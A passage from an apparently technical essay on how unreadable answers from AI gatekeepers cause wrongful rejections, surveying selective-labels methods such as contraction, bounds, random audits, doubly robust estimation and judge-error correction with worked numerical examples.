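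The definition of a candidate is also open to argument, because it covers people who submit the necessary items "in the format required by the employer". An employer might claim that a file the tool could not process was not in the required format. That argument would be weak if the applicant followed the instructions and the model garbled its own answer.

An audit under this rule could also miss the groups that unreadable answers are most likely to affect. The categories do not include language, dialect or file format, so a gap between English and Polish applications would appear only if it coincided with a gap between ethnic categories. The auditor may also exclude a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and publish the category's size and rate.

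The city's audit provisions set no minimum ratio. The US four-fifths guideline does, and 0.82 narrowly passes it, but that ratio compares acceptance rates and doesn't measure wrongful rejections. The gatekeeper is 2.4 times as likely to reject an acceptable item from group B as one from group A (28.0% against 11.8%). With 1,000 items from group B, the difference in acceptance rates is far too large to attribute to chance, but with only 50, it would not be statistically significant.

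National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission projected in its agenda that it would finish rescinding the guideline in November 2026, effective January 2027, although no final rule had been published at the time of writing. New York City's calculation follows the same federal guidelines, but the city wrote the formulas into its own rule, so they should remain in force if the guideline is rescinded.

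## Selective labels: outcomes known only for what was let through

In a test on items that people have already judged, every decision the gatekeeper makes can be checked against a known answer. Once the gatekeeper is in use, its operator usually judges its decisions by what happens later, such as whether a hired applicant does the job well or a delivered email draws a complaint. Only accepted items have such outcomes. Nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the data don't show which rejections were wrong.

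This problem takes its name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, whose main example is bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if a judge releases them beforehand. Anyone who tests a prediction model on released defendants is therefore testing it on people whom judges already considered safe.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right, but it had no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted. An operator whose gate fails closed needs to know whether a looser gate would have been better, but can learn from such records only whether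 a stricter one would have been.

Medicine has an older form of the problem. As Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer recount in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased if only some patients have the definitive test, which is called verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a scan flags 70 of them along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors take a biopsy from everyone the scan flagged but from only one in ten of the others, which on average finds 3 of the 30 ill patients the scan missed. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 70 of 73 illnesses, or 96%, when it really caught 70%. The extreme case is a gatekeeper whose rejections nobody checks. Every item known to be good is then one it accepted, so its recall appears to be 100%.

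### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, 1,000 to each. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants and a stricter one releases 700. To compare a model with the stricter judge, a researcher would:

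1. take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes;
2. rank them by the model's estimate of risk;
3. remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700, the number the stricter judge released;
4. count how many of those 700 failed to appear in court.

If 70 failed to appear, the model's failure rate is 7% of the 1,000 cases. If 98 of the 700 defendants the stricter judge released failed to appear, that judge's failure rate is 9.8%, also out of 1,000 cases, so the model did better at the same leniency.

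Random assignment is essential, because otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier cases. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the most lenient one must have handled enough cases for a reliable count. In this example, the method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, since no judge released a larger share of defendants. *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* calls the need for judges at a given level of leniency a major drawback. The paper's alternative works at any level, but it assumes that all judges rank defendants' risk in the same way and differ only in how much risk they accept.

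Contraction also never releases the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed, but a model working alone might release some of them. If the judge had noticed a danger that isn't in the records, the model would do worse in practice than contraction suggests.

### Two parsers in place of two judges

A gatekeeper's operator could create the same conditions by randomly assigning items to two gates that use the same model and prompt but different parsers. In the invented example, the parser fails on 20% of group B's items. Suppose a looser parser, which ignores code fences and stray remarks, fails on 5%, and failures are still unrelated to merit. The table shows the average result for 1,000 items from group B at each gate.

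| | Strict parser | Looser parser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Items accepted | 464 | 551 | 87 |
| Accepted items that prove acceptable | 432 | 513 | 81 |

The looser parser lets in 87 more items, and 81 of them (93%) are good. The operator can work this out from the outcomes of accepted items alone. For contraction, the looser gate serves as the lenient judge. To test a new model at the strict gate's acceptance rate, the operator would remove the 87 items that the new model scores lowest from the 551 that the looser gate accepted, then count the bad ones among the remaining 464. The strict gate let in 32 bad items, so the new model is better if fewer than 32 remain.

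*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out the conditions for this kind of comparison by treating the assigned decision-maker as an "instrumental variable". The choice of decision-maker must affect how often items get through, and it must be unrelated to the quality of the items. It must also affect the recorded outcome only by determining whether anyone sees that outcome. Random assignment to two parsers should meet all three conditions, but sending Korean items to one gate and English items to the other would break the second.

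Chen and colleagues also show that the ratio in the example, 81 to 87, equals the share of good items among all items of the same recorded kind if, in addition, the effect of switching decision-makers on an item's chance of acceptance is unrelated to its quality. This assumption fails for parsers. A looser parser admits an extra item only if the model's garbled answer contained an acceptance, and the model accepts good items far more often than bad ones. The ratio is therefore 93%, although only 60% of group B's items are acceptable. The 93% is correct for the items that the strict parser loses and the looser one would accept, but not for the other unreadable items. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and derive bounds for cases where they fail.

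Parsers are easier to compare than judges. D'Amour points out that a human decision can't be repeated under other conditions, because nobody can see what a loan officer would have decided on the same case without the AI's advice. With parsers, an operator can run both on every stored answer and see exactly where they disagree. The operator then needs to randomize only the 87 items that the looser parser alone would accept, and could let half of them through and watch what happens while treating every other item as before.

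Outcomes are still unknown under either gate for the 50 answers that neither parser can read and for every item that the model clearly rejected.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

Another approach is to fit a model on the accepted cases that predicts outcomes from recorded features, then apply it to the rejected cases. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) call this extrapolation in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* and describe two versions. One uses the model's predictions only to fill in the missing outcomes. The other also replaces the known outcomes with predictions, so that every case has an estimated risk, instead of some having estimates and others yes-or-no results.

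The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome (the missing-at-random condition). It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance (positivity).

Coston and colleagues tested it on 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of funded applicants. Unfunded applications have no real outcomes, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the bank's data, then hid whether applicants who weren't funded in the simulation had defaulted.

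When tested only on funded applicants, every method appeared to have a smaller gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions than it had among all applicants. Models trained only on funded loans also appeared to rank applicants more accurately than they really did. Training with extrapolated outcomes reduced the gap without reducing accuracy. However, the simulation drew both funding and default from the recorded features alone, so the missing-at-random condition held by design. The test therefore shows that the method can work when its assumption is true, but not whether real loan officers' decisions satisfy it.

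Naive extrapolation from a gatekeeper's accepted items would badly overestimate how many good items its default rejected. About 93% of group B's accepted items are acceptable. Applying that rate to the 200 items with unreadable answers would suggest that the default wrongly rejected 186 good ones, when the true number is 120. The rate is too high for these items because, unlike the accepted ones, they hadn't passed the model's judgement.

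The estimate improves if a person or a better parser can recover verdicts from the raw answers. In the example, the recovered verdicts for the 200 items would be 116 accepts and 84 rejects. The 116 items with accept verdicts resemble those accepted from readable answers, so the 93% rate correctly predicts 108 good ones. Of the 84 items with reject verdicts, 12 are good, but the gate never accepts such items, so there are no outcomes from which to estimate that number.

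### Cases that nobody ever accepts

Those 84 items violate positivity. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels often cause this violation, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Decision-makers are trying to predict the outcome themselves, so they all reject a case that looks obviously bad, and no case like it ever receives an outcome. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting the released defendants can't help with such a case, because none of them is similar. A model can only apply patterns learned from other defendants, and those patterns may not hold for this one.

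Their remedy is to infer some of the missing outcomes from the experts' agreement. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. If the model predicts almost no chance (below 5% in their experiments) of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they assume the experts were right and fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected. Standard corrections can then handle the remaining cases.

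They tried this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was living away from home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels didn't change overall accuracy, probably because workers seldom dismissed a call with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls, always correctly. A model trained only on investigated cases did poorly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated cases alone didn't reveal the problem.

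The method assumes that agreement among experts is a sign they are right. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), warns that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone generally can't rule this out.

A gatekeeper that fails closed rejects every application for which the model's answer is unreadable, regardless of merit. If the model garbles its answer whenever an application contains a certain kind of table, the gate rejects all of those applications. A researcher who mistook this consistency for expertise would label them all as bad. Inferring labels from consistent rejections is safer when several different models rejected an item with readable verdicts, though models also tend to share mistakes.

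### When accepted items train the next gatekeeper

Operators often replace or retrain a gatekeeper using data from the previous one. Suppose a company finds its language model too slow and trains a small classifier on the log, with "accept" and "reject" as the labels. In the log, 88.2% of group A's acceptable items are labelled "accept", compared with 72.0% of group B's. The classifier can learn that features typical of group B, such as its language, indicate a bad item. It returns a number instead of text, so its answers are never unreadable, but it can still score group B's items as worse because the old model's parsing failures were logged as "reject".

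Training only on the outcomes of accepted items avoids those false labels but can fail in another way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that an operator repeatedly retrains on the cases the previous version accepted. Performative predictions change the population they are about, as when applicants learn to send plain text because tables seem to fail. The paper's simplest example shows that retraining can go wrong even if the population never changes.

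In this example, every item is good. Each item has a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of items and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to B. It gives each item the score θ × x, treats a higher score as a higher chance of being good, and accepts items that score 0 or more.

When all outcomes are known, the best value of θ is 0. A larger value would improve the predictions for the 10% but worsen them for the 90%. At 0, every item scores 0 and gets in. But suppose the first model has a θ slightly above 0. It accepts only the items with x = 1, and all of them turn out to be good. A larger θ always fits those outcomes better, so retraining raises it to B. The next model accepts the same 10%, so further retraining never lowers θ. Since B can be any size, θ can end up arbitrarily far from 0 while everything the model lets in is good.

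The 90% could be applications in a language in which the first gatekeeper gives garbled answers. The operator would see excellent hires and no failures, and each round of retraining would make the model more confident.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that the operator set a lowest and highest plausible chance that each rejected item is good, then train the model against the least favourable value in that range. For a common type of model, the error in each round is at most proportional to the share of items rejected times the average width of their ranges. A range from 0% to 100% always contains the true chance but gives little protection, so the method depends on knowing something about the rejected items. In a simulation of lending, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every outcome known.

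#### Disparity measured among the accepted

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, examines how selective labels affect measures of fairness. It proves that the gap between groups can be zero among accepted cases even when it is not zero overall. One measure it covers, equality of opportunity, compares recall between groups. Among accepted cases, recall is 100% in every group by definition, so the measured gap is always zero, whatever the true gap is.

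An operator might instead use a model to guess the outcomes of rejected items. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those guesses affect a comparison of the share of good items in each group:

apparent gap = true gap + (rejection rate × prediction error in one group) − (rejection rate × prediction error in the other)

The prediction error is how much the model overestimates, on average, the share of good items among those the gate rejected. That share is 16.4% in group A and 31.3% in group B, because more of group B's rejections come from parsing failures. Suppose the model was trained mostly on group A and predicts 16.4% for both groups. Its error in group B is then −14.9 percentage points. Multiplying this by group B's rejection rate of 53.6% gives an error of about −8 points for the group as a whole. Group B would seem to contain 52% good items instead of 60%, and its lower acceptance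 rate would look partly justified.

The errors can also hide a real gap by offsetting it. A system trained to minimise the apparent gap may shrink it in this way, without treating anyone more fairly.

### Reversed predictions in heart patients

In Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer's recent paper, selective labels seem to have inverted a useful model. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is quick and routine in an emergency department, but confirming a blocked coronary artery requires catheterisation, an invasive test in which doctors thread a tube to the heart. Models therefore learn from the patients doctors chose to test.

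The researchers trained three models on catheterised patients to predict from the ECG who would need a stent or bypass within 10 days. They applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis to check the predictions against, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days, a standard measure of short-term heart risk.

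They trained more models, each to recognise one condition, on 13,589 patients from a hospital in Chongqing. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Condition the model learned to predict | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Major heart event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
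| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attack from a fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| All acute coronary syndromes together | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The three models trained on stents and bypasses did well among tested patients but worse than chance among untested patients. The model for unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG normal, was the most misleading. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth with its lowest scores had a major heart event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with its highest scores.

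Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually goes for catheterisation only if the doctor has some other reason for concern, such as worrying symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model that sees only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign. Untested patients with normal ECGs are much more likely to be well.

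In a simulation of this process, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.378. Reweighting the tested patients by their probability of being tested given their ECG did not change it, because the weights still omitted the doctor's other reasons for testing. Including those reasons raised it to 0.638.

The evidence from real patients is less direct. In the first comparison, both the patients and the outcome differ, and someone can have a major heart event for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. The Chongqing models are more informative because they were all evaluated on the same untested patients and the same outcome, and their scores ranged from 0.310 to 0.709 depending on what they were trained to predict.

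Something similar could happen to a gatekeeper if staff let some rejected items through by hand. Suppose a recruiter looks at an application with an unreadable answer only when a colleague has recommended the applicant. Those applicants may do very well, and a model trained on the outcomes could learn that an odd file format predicts success, even though it wouldn't for applicants whom nobody recommended.

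### What stored inputs and answers make possible

The ECG study's data did not include the doctor's reasons, just as court data do not include a judge's impression of a defendant. D'Amour calls such unrecorded inputs "intangibles". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when the decision-maker saw more than the record contains, the data can generally determine a new system's performance only to within a range. An exact answer is possible if outcomes are missing at random given the record and every kind of case has a real chance of acceptance.

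Selection by an AI gatekeeper should be easier to correct than selection by a judge, because the model has no private impressions. Apart from some random variation, the answer depends on the prompt, the item, the model and its settings. An operator who stores these, along with the raw answer and the parser version, has a record of nearly everything that led to a rejection, including a stray remark after the closing bracket or the French "Réponse : Non" that an English-only parser missed.

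Almost no two items have the same text, so the analyst has to reduce each item to features such as language, length, format and the verdict the model seems to have intended. If the list omits something that affects both readability and merit, the problem of hidden information returns. But the analyst can return to the stored text and add the missing feature, which nobody can do for a judge's impression from years ago.

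The second condition, positivity, is harder to meet. If a gatekeeper always gives the same answer to the same item, each item was either certain to be accepted or had no chance. But many models vary their wording at random, so an operator can estimate a stored item's chance of acceptance by rerunning it. If 15 of 20 reruns give a readable acceptance, the original chance was about 75%, and if the item was blocked, accepted items with similar chances can stand in for it. An item that gets no readable acceptance in 20 reruns has no such counterparts. The reruns also require the original model, since a newer version may format its answers differently.

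*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) supports recording these probabilities. It deals with systems that send each request to one of several language models, so the operator sees only the chosen model's result. When the log included the true probability of each choice, corrections based on the log alone worked as well as a method that used additional randomised evaluations. Neither method could remove errors made by a distorted evaluator, so if an operator uses a biased model to judge how accepted items turned out, knowing the probabilities won't correct its judgements.

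Storing rejected items helps most when the missing outcome is a fact about the item itself. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes a label that exists for every item but stays hidden after a rejection from one that exists only if the item is accepted. A person can read a blocked prompt years later and determine whether it contained a password, because that label existed all along. An applicant's performance in a job exists only if they are hired, so a recruiter who reads a rejected application can judge only whether it deserved an interview.

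When a filter blocks a request or the request times out, there may be no answer to store, but the operator can still keep the item and send it again. Storage also creates risks. For example, the prompts that PolicyGuard blocks include the passwords and customer records it is meant to protect, so a log of them would need at least as much protection as the original data.

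## Estimating how much was wrongly rejected

In the invented example, the gatekeeper wrongly rejects 168 of group B's 600 acceptable items, 120 of them because of unreadable answers. A real operator would have to estimate these numbers, using either assumptions about the missing labels or new labels.

### Bounds

The most cautious estimate assumes nothing about the missing labels. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since 1989, and his *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains its logic. Suppose people have labelled all 800 of group B's readable items and found 480 acceptable. The 200 unreadable items could all be unacceptable or all acceptable, so the group's acceptable share lies between 48% (480 of 1,000) and 68% (680 of 1,000). The width of this range always equals the share of unlabelled items, so collecting more items doesn't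 narrow it if the parser keeps failing at the same rate.

If the operator knows the outcomes of only the 464 accepted items, 432 of which turned out well, the other 536 outcomes are unknown. The share of all 1,000 items that would turn out well could then be anywhere from 43.2% to 96.8%.

Bounds on the acceptable share also give bounds on recall. With all readable items labelled, group B has between 480 and 680 acceptable items, of which the gate accepted 432, so its recall is between 63.5% and 90%. Group A's recall, calculated the same way, is between 87.0% and 90%. The true figures are 72% for group B and 88.2% for group A, but because the ranges overlap, the bounds can't rule out equal recall for the two groups.

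Bounds on the difference between two conditions are wider than bounds on either one, because the widths add up. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier verdicts in a conversation sway a model's next yes-or-no judgement. The software could not parse 9.71% of answers when there was no earlier conversation, and 6.29% after a run of rejections, so assumption-free bounds on the difference would be 16 percentage points wide. The paper's main check, which is less strict, is to leave out Claude Opus 4.6, which gave unparseable answers 22% of the time in every condition and caused most of the unevenness. The main conclusions hold without it.

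According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) argues that researchers who report only bounds may leave out something they know. For example, an operator who has compared two parsers may have wide bounds for group B as a whole but know that 93% of the items rescued by the looser parser are good. It makes sense to report both the bounds and that figure.

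### Narrowing the bounds

The usual shortcut is to assume that labels are missing at random. The 200 unreadable items would then be 60% acceptable, like the 800 readable ones, and the default would have rejected 120 good items. That is correct here because the example was built that way. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Weaker assumptions can still help a good deal with the estimate.

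One of them concerns the causes of failure. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies an HIV survey in Malawi in which some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. It assumes that these losses were unrelated to HIV status and makes no assumption about the other missing results. If a network fault unrelated to merit caused 150 of group B's 200 failures, the operator can set those items aside and calculate bounds for the other 850, of which between 480 and 530 are acceptable. The range for the acceptable share narrows from 48–68% to 56.5–62.4%.

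Estimating how much was wrongly rejected requires a log of why each answer failed and some judgement about which causes are harmless. Xu and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, more than half of the failures were either scores given in words or answers cut off before the score. A score in words, such as "Score: high", is clearly related to the missing number.

An instrumental variable, such as random assignment to one of two parsers, can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three treat similar patients, and the survival rate in question is the same for each group, it must lie in all three ranges. The second and third ranges together limit it to 50–60%, and the first, though the narrowest, doesn't limit it further.

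The gain can be small. Suppose group B's items go at random to the strict or the looser parser, and the operator learns only how accepted items turn out. With the strict parser, the share of good items could be anywhere from 43.2% to 96.8%. The looser parser accepts 551 items per thousand, 513 of them good, so the range is 51.3% to 96.2%. Combining the two results raises the strict parser's lower limit by about eight points but reduces its upper limit by only 0.6 points, because the operator still learns nothing about the items that the model clearly rejects.

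*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. Readers who doubt that the network fault was harmless can then use the wider bounds.

### A random audit

An audit replaces the assumption with new labels. Suppose the operator draws 50 of group B's 200 unreadable items at random, has a person judge each one, and finds 30 acceptable. Each audited item represents four, so the operator estimates that the default rejected 30 × 4 = 120 acceptable items. The 95% margin of error is about ±24 items. Auditing 100 items would reduce it to about ±14.

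Fifty readings are enough to show that group B's recall is lower than group A's, which the bounds left open. If the readable items are already labelled, group B now has between 576 and 624 acceptable items, and its recall is between 69% and 75%. Group A's recall is at least 87%.

Labelling 800 readable items is a lot of work, though, and the operator can sample those too. Of the 336 items that the model rejected with a readable verdict, suppose a person reads 56, or one in six, and finds 8 acceptable. Each of these stands for six items. The estimated number of wrongful rejections is

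30 × 4 + 8 × 6 = 168,

with a margin of about 37. If the outcomes of accepted items are already known, 106 readings therefore put group B's recall between 68% and 77%.

This method is called inverse probability weighting because each item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being sampled. An item with a one-in-four chance counts four times when it is sampled, so on average it counts once. Without the weights, the operator would apply the acceptable share of the audited items (38 of 106, or 36%) to all 536 rejected items and estimate 192 wrongful rejections. That estimate is too high because the audit sampled unreadable items at a higher rate, and those items are more often acceptable.

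The estimate is unreliable when some items have a very small chance of being sampled. If the operator reads only one in a hundred rejected items of some kind, a single good one adds 100 to the estimate.

All of this assumes that the person's judgement is right. Random sampling ensures only that the audited items are representative.

### The counterfactual score

An operator can also use weighting without an audit, by letting readable answers stand in for unreadable ones. The operator must then estimate the probabilities from the data instead of choosing them.

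*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines the counterfactual score of a classifier that may decline to answer as its expected performance if it had not been allowed to abstain. Selective accuracy, by contrast, covers only the answers the classifier gave.

In one of their examples, a classifier judges 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy items correctly. It would be right on 80% of the hard ones, but it abstains on 40 of them at random and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its selective accuracy is 58 of 60, or 97%, and its counterfactual score is 90%. A second classifier is the same except that it would be right on only 60% of the hard items. Its selective accuracy is only slightly lower, at 93%, but its counterfactual score is 80%.

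The evaluator sees only the answers that were given, and can estimate the score if two conditions hold. Scores must be missing at random given the item, and every item must have some chance of an answer (positivity). There are then three ways to do it:

- The plug-in method predicts the score of every item from the answered ones and averages the predictions.
- Inverse probability weighting counts each answered hard item five times, because it had a one-in-five chance of an answer. This gives (50 + 8 × 5) / 100, or 90%.
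- The doubly robust method starts with the predictions and uses the weights to correct them.

For each item, the doubly robust method calculates

predicted score + (actual score − predicted score) / chance of an answer,

leaving out the second term if there was no answer, and then averages over all items. Suppose the prediction for hard items is 90% when it should be 80%. The plug-in estimate is 95%. But the 10 answered hard items have 8 correct answers instead of the predicted 9, and weighting this shortfall of 1 by five takes 5 points off, which gives 90%. Now suppose the prediction is right but the evaluator puts the chance of an answer at one in four. Weighting alone would give 82%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 90%, because there is no shortfall to weight. It is wrong only if both ingredients are wrong, and its bias is then roughly proportional to the product of the two errors.

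Choe and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 items each, comparing two classifiers that abstained mostly on borderline cases. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true difference in 5% of runs. The table shows how often each method's interval missed it when the ingredients came from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) or a "super learner" that combines several kinds of model.

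| Method | Missed, random forest | Missed, super learner | Interval width, super learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 64% | 91% | 0.01 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14% | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 5% | 0.06 |

The doubly robust interval missed the true value every time when both of the models it relies on were simple linear ones, because neither model was close to correct. It also began to miss too often when some items had less than a 20% chance of an answer.

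On 5,000 photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, the method correctly found no difference between classifiers that shared the same underlying predictions, and it detected a difference where one existed. In one of these comparisons, the classifiers abstained by a fixed rule, which violates positivity. The interval was still right, but only because both classifiers abstained on similar photographs and would have done about equally well on them.

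### Whether it carries over to garbled answers

A gatekeeper's counterfactual score is the accuracy it would have if its parser could read everything. It helps in deciding whether to fix the parser, but it doesn't measure how many good items were wrongly rejected. In group B, a perfect parser would let through 108 of the 120 rejected good items, and the model would still wrongly reject the other 12.

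Choe and colleagues prove that scores are missing at random whenever the test items are independent of the classifier's training data. The proof assumes that the item determines the prediction, and that the decision to abstain depends only on the item and separate random noise. When a language model samples its words, the noise is not separate, because the same random draw affects both the verdict and whether the output is garbled.

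Suppose a guard model is given the same harmless question about poisons 100 times. In 60 runs it leans towards accepting and returns that verdict in valid JSON. In the other 40 it leans towards rejecting, but 30 of these answers are refusals with no verdict. The model's lean is right in 60% of runs, yet 60 of its 70 readable verdicts (86%) are right. Comparing this question with similar ones won't remove this overestimate, because it arises within a single question. For a harmful question with the same pattern, the readable verdicts make the model look worse than it is.

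Some evidence suggests that this could happen. Katzy and colleagues list overeager refusals among the causes of parse failures in their tests. For *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent 25 models the same prompts twice. When choosing the more relevant of two passages, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the time, gave malformed answers another 22.4% of the time, and was inconsistent on more than a fifth of identical prompts. On two other tasks, less than 1% of its answers were missing. These figures show that refusals, malformed answers and unstable verdicts can occur together, but not that refusals hide rejections in particular.

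The difficulty affects estimates of the model's verdicts more than estimates of merit. Whether a question is harmless doesn't change from one run to the next, so among items with identical text, random garbling can't depend on merit. An analyst estimating merit only has to worry about leaving out some feature of the text.

A more common problem is a failure of positivity, the assumption that every kind of item has some chance of getting a readable answer. If an odd table garbles the answer every time, no readable answer exists to represent items with that table. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran all but one of their models at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random variation. In 33 of 98 combinations of model and task, the verdicts agreed on at least 99% of repeated prompts. An item that garbles such a model's answer once will probably do so again.

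Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors to reveal the hidden prediction for an agreed minimum share of abstentions. A random audit does the same for a gatekeeper, since every item, even the odd table, has a chance of being judged. Without an audit, the operator can combine an estimate with bounds, as *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does for cases that a system never lets anyone observe. Suppose 140 of group B's 200 unreadable items sometimes get a readable answer when rerun, and weighting gives an estimate of 84 acceptable items among them. The other 60 fail every time, so between 0 and 60 of them could be acceptable. The default then wrongly rejected between 84 and 144 acceptable items.

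### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An operator may prefer to have a second model judge the rejected items, because it can read all of them. Its mistakes then bias the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists have used for screening tests since 1978. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable items that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable items that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all items, then

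acceptable share = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the second model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Of group B's 200 unreadable items, it accepts 108 of the 120 good ones and 24 of the 80 bad ones, for a total of 132 (66%). The formula gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%, which matches the 120 good items out of 200.

The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw count almost never did. Their method works even if the calibration set and the test set contain different shares of good items, a difference that would bias several rival methods. But it requires the judge to make mistakes at the same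 rates in both sets.

That condition fails if an analyst pools groups whose answers are unreadable at different rates. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether group B's low acceptance rate reflects lower merit, but judges merit by the gatekeeper's decisions and counts every unreadable answer as a rejection.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Items accepted | Estimate with pooled rates | Estimate with the group's own rates |
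|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88.2% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 60% |
| Group B | 72.0% | 92.0% | 46.4% | 47.7% | 60% |
| Both groups | 86.7% | 90.4% | | | |

The pooled rates mostly reflect group A, which submits ten times as many items. Applying them to group B produces an estimated gap in merit of more than 13 points between the groups, even though they are equally good and the gap comes from the parser's failures.

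Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of item, such as long and short answers. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group items by the judge's confidence instead, and keep each group's error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and helped most when human labels were scarce.

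Scarce labels limit the precision of estimates for a small group. With 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable calibration items from group B, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 14 points. Having people judge 100 random items from the group, without a model, gives a margin of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

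The estimate is least reliable when the judge approves nearly everything. If sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 20%, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one point in p moves the estimate by ten points. Adding more judges may not help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed 26% of the invalid ones. The checkers also failed to label 9.7% of the items, so an auditing model can produce unreadable answers too.

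### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed his selection model in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. Unlike the weighting methods, it allows hidden factors to affect both an outcome and whether it is observed.

Heckman's model has two equations. One predicts whether an answer is readable, and the other predicts the item's merit on a numerical scale. Each includes a hidden factor, and the two factors may be correlated. If they are, items with readable answers differ in average merit from items overall, and the difference grows as readable answers become rarer. The model assumes that the hidden factors follow a joint normal distribution, which determines how fast the difference grows.

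To estimate the correlation reliably, the analyst needs something that changes readability without affecting merit. The wording of the prompt can do this. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a strict parser rejected 188 of 306 answers when the prompt used a neutral criterion and 23 of 306 when it used a strict one. In every rejected answer, the model had put its JSON inside a code fence.

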